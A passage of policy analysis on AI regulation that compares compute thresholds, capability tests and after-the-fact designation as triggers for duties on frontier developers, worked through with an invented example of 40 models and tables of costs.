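| Bommasani and colleagues, several measures together | Probably |
| Capability definition | Yes, if somebody tests the model |

A test based on AI spending resolves half of Bommasani and colleagues' objection to size tests. It excludes a supermarket chain that is only trying AI out, but it still does not cover a small firm with a dangerous model.

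Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this perhaps the more worrying objection to their approach. They reply that the leading companies will still pose distinctive risks, so rules for those companies will be necessary even if not sufficient. They admit that they have no very good answer for how to regulate dangerous models from everyone else, beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Anthropic also recommends public defences against biological and cyber attacks, which would help wherever the danger came from.

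A size test does little harm as long as only rich companies can build dangerous models, but that may not last. If a capability costs $300 million in computing to train today and efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will cost about $8 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. By the end of 2028, a size test could exempt dozens of developers of dangerous models, even if it exempts none today.

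Early coverage matters more because the weights are open, and any useful duty has to apply before the firm publishes them. Khan points out that a developer can't observe incidents once the weights are out, so a duty to report them would achieve little. Counting users would be just as hard, and an authority that designated the model after its release couldn't recall the copies.

A reasonable compromise would be to drop the size test for notification and for a single capability test, but keep it for expensive duties such as yearly audits. Khan warns that evaluation and audit requirements can make it costly for start-ups to enter the frontier tier, and that much depends on who pays. Since the US has roughly five frontier developers, Khan suggests that the government could carry out assessments itself, which would also spare small firms the cost.

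### Forty invented models

To see how the choice of trigger depends on the cost of errors, take an invented example in which developers release 40 models in a year and 8 of them belong to the target class. A regulator is considering four triggers:

| Trigger | Models caught | Misses | False catches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: above 10^26 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 75% |
| B: above 10^25 | 18 | 1 | 11 | 39% |
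| C: above 10^25, then a capability test | 8 | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| D: C plus designation | 9 | 1 | 2 | 78% |

A and C have the same precision, but C catches six of the eight target models and A catches only three. Anyone who judged the triggers by complaints from wrongly covered developers would notice little difference.

Let a false catch cost 1, a capability test 0.2 and a miss M. C and D test the 18 models above 10^25, which costs 3.6. If designation is free for now, the totals are:

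- A: 5M + 1
- B: M + 11
- C: 2M + 2 + 3.6 = 2M + 5.6
- D: M + 2 + 3.6 = M + 5.6

The test in C removes nine of B's eleven false catches, but it also wrongly clears one target model. B is better than C when M + 11 < 2M + 5.6, which means when a miss is more than 5.4 times as bad as a false catch.

| Cost of a miss | A | B | C | D | Cover all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 32 |
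| 3 | 16 | 14 | 11.6 | 8.6 | 32 |
| 10 | 51 | 21 | 25.6 | 15.6 | 32 |
| 30 | 151 | 41 | 65.6 | 35.6 | 32 |

If the regulator can't designate models, A is the best trigger when a miss is less than about 1.5 times as bad as a false catch, C is best between 1.5 and 5.4 times, and B is best between 5.4 and 21 times. Above 21, the regulator should cover all 40 models, because even B misses one. Someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false catch therefore shouldn't support any of the four triggers, at least for this duty.

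### How accurate the test has to be

The test in C is fairly good. It wrongly clears one of the seven target models above 10^25 and wrongly catches two of the eleven others. If it instead wrongly clears m target models and wrongly catches w others, B is cheaper than C when

M > (7.4 − w) / m.

| Target models wrongly cleared, of 7 | Others wrongly caught, of 11 | B beats C once a miss costs more than |
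|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 |

One more wrongly cleared model changes the comparison more than two more false catches. With three wrongly cleared, C is never the best choice, because either A or B costs less whatever a miss costs. If testing costs 0.5 per model instead of 0.2, the total for testing is 9, and C can't beat B even if a miss costs very little.

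With real tests, the number of dangerous models wrongly cleared would be harder to establish than the number of safe models wrongly flagged, just as recall is harder to measure than precision. A regulator that doesn't know how often its test clears dangerous models should be reluctant to end all of a developer's duties when a model passes.

### What designation is worth

In the example, D looks better than B and C at every value of M because designation recovers one missed model at no cost. In practice, an authority has to find the model, investigate it and defend its decision. If this work costs d, D's total becomes M + 5.6 + d. Designation is then worth adding to C if d is less than M. D's total is also lower than B's if d is less than 5.4, whatever the value of M, because both triggers miss one model.

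When d is 3, D has the lowest total loss of the four triggers once the loss from a miss exceeds 3. When d is 6, B has a lower total loss than D, so the regulator would do better to cover every model above 10^25 FLOP than to run a test and then look for the test's mistakes.

Speed matters as much as cost. Suppose designation comes halfway through the period in which the model could do harm, and so prevents only half of the harm. With d still at 3, D's total is 1.5M + 8.6. That is lower than C's only if a miss costs more than 6, and lower than B's only if a miss costs less than 4.8, so D's total is never the lowest. The long investigations under the Digital Markets Act suggest that such a delay is realistic. For an open model, designation after release would probably prevent much less than half of the harm.

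### Matching the duties to the trigger

So far every false catch has cost the same, but a notification costs a developer very little and a ban on release can cost it a great deal. The right line therefore depends on the duty. In the invented example, suppose a notification costs $20,000 and a three-month ban costs $30 million. The last two columns show how much good the duty must do for each target model in the group to make up for its cost to the others:

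| Training compute | Target models | Others | Notification | Three-month ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | 3 | 1 | About $7,000 | $10 million |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 4 | 10 | $50,000 | $75 million |
| Below 10^25 | 1 | 21 | $420,000 | $630 million |

Notification is easy to justify for the middle group, because its benefits cover its cost if early warning of a dangerous model is worth even $50,000 to the public. To be justified, a ban on the whole middle group would have to prevent $75 million of harm for each target model, which is possible but needs much better evidence. Trigger B has an overall precision of 39%, but only 29% of the 14 models it adds to trigger A are in the target class. The 29% figure is the relevant one for a legislature considering lowering the line.

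Notification is useful only if somebody acts on it, so a wide trigger for light duties works best when it identifies which models to check against a narrower trigger for heavy duties. In the example, the developers of all 18 models above 10^25 would notify the regulator and take the test, and only the developers of the eight models that C covers would face the heavy duties.

Heim and Koessler also allow for precautions based on compute alone, provided that the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. For example, a developer might have to guard its model's weights closely until the test results arrive. This would protect against theft in the riskiest period and only briefly inconvenience the developers of the ten models that pass the test.

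*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to audits. It defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best, and recommends a basic audit for all of them. For the companies closest to the state of the art, it recommends a more demanding audit, in which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them.

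Wide triggers can also overload a regulator. OpenAI's blueprint would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before release, but would let developers release them anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan objects that this would make the rule weakest when the agency was busiest. If CAISI had to evaluate the 18 models above 10^25 and could finish only 12 in time, an average of 2.3 target models would be released without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Without an extension, this kind of requirement needs a trigger narrow enough for the agency's staff to keep up.

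Anthropic wants governments to have some way to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It lists possible limits on that power, such as making the agency go to court or letting a developer challenge a decision through fast judicial review. These limits protect developers and also affect how wide the trigger can be. If a court lifted mistaken bans after one month instead of three, and the cost fell in proportion, each mistake would cost $10 million instead of $30 million. A ban on the middle group would then have to prevent only $25 million of harm per target model, so the legislature could justify a wider trigger.
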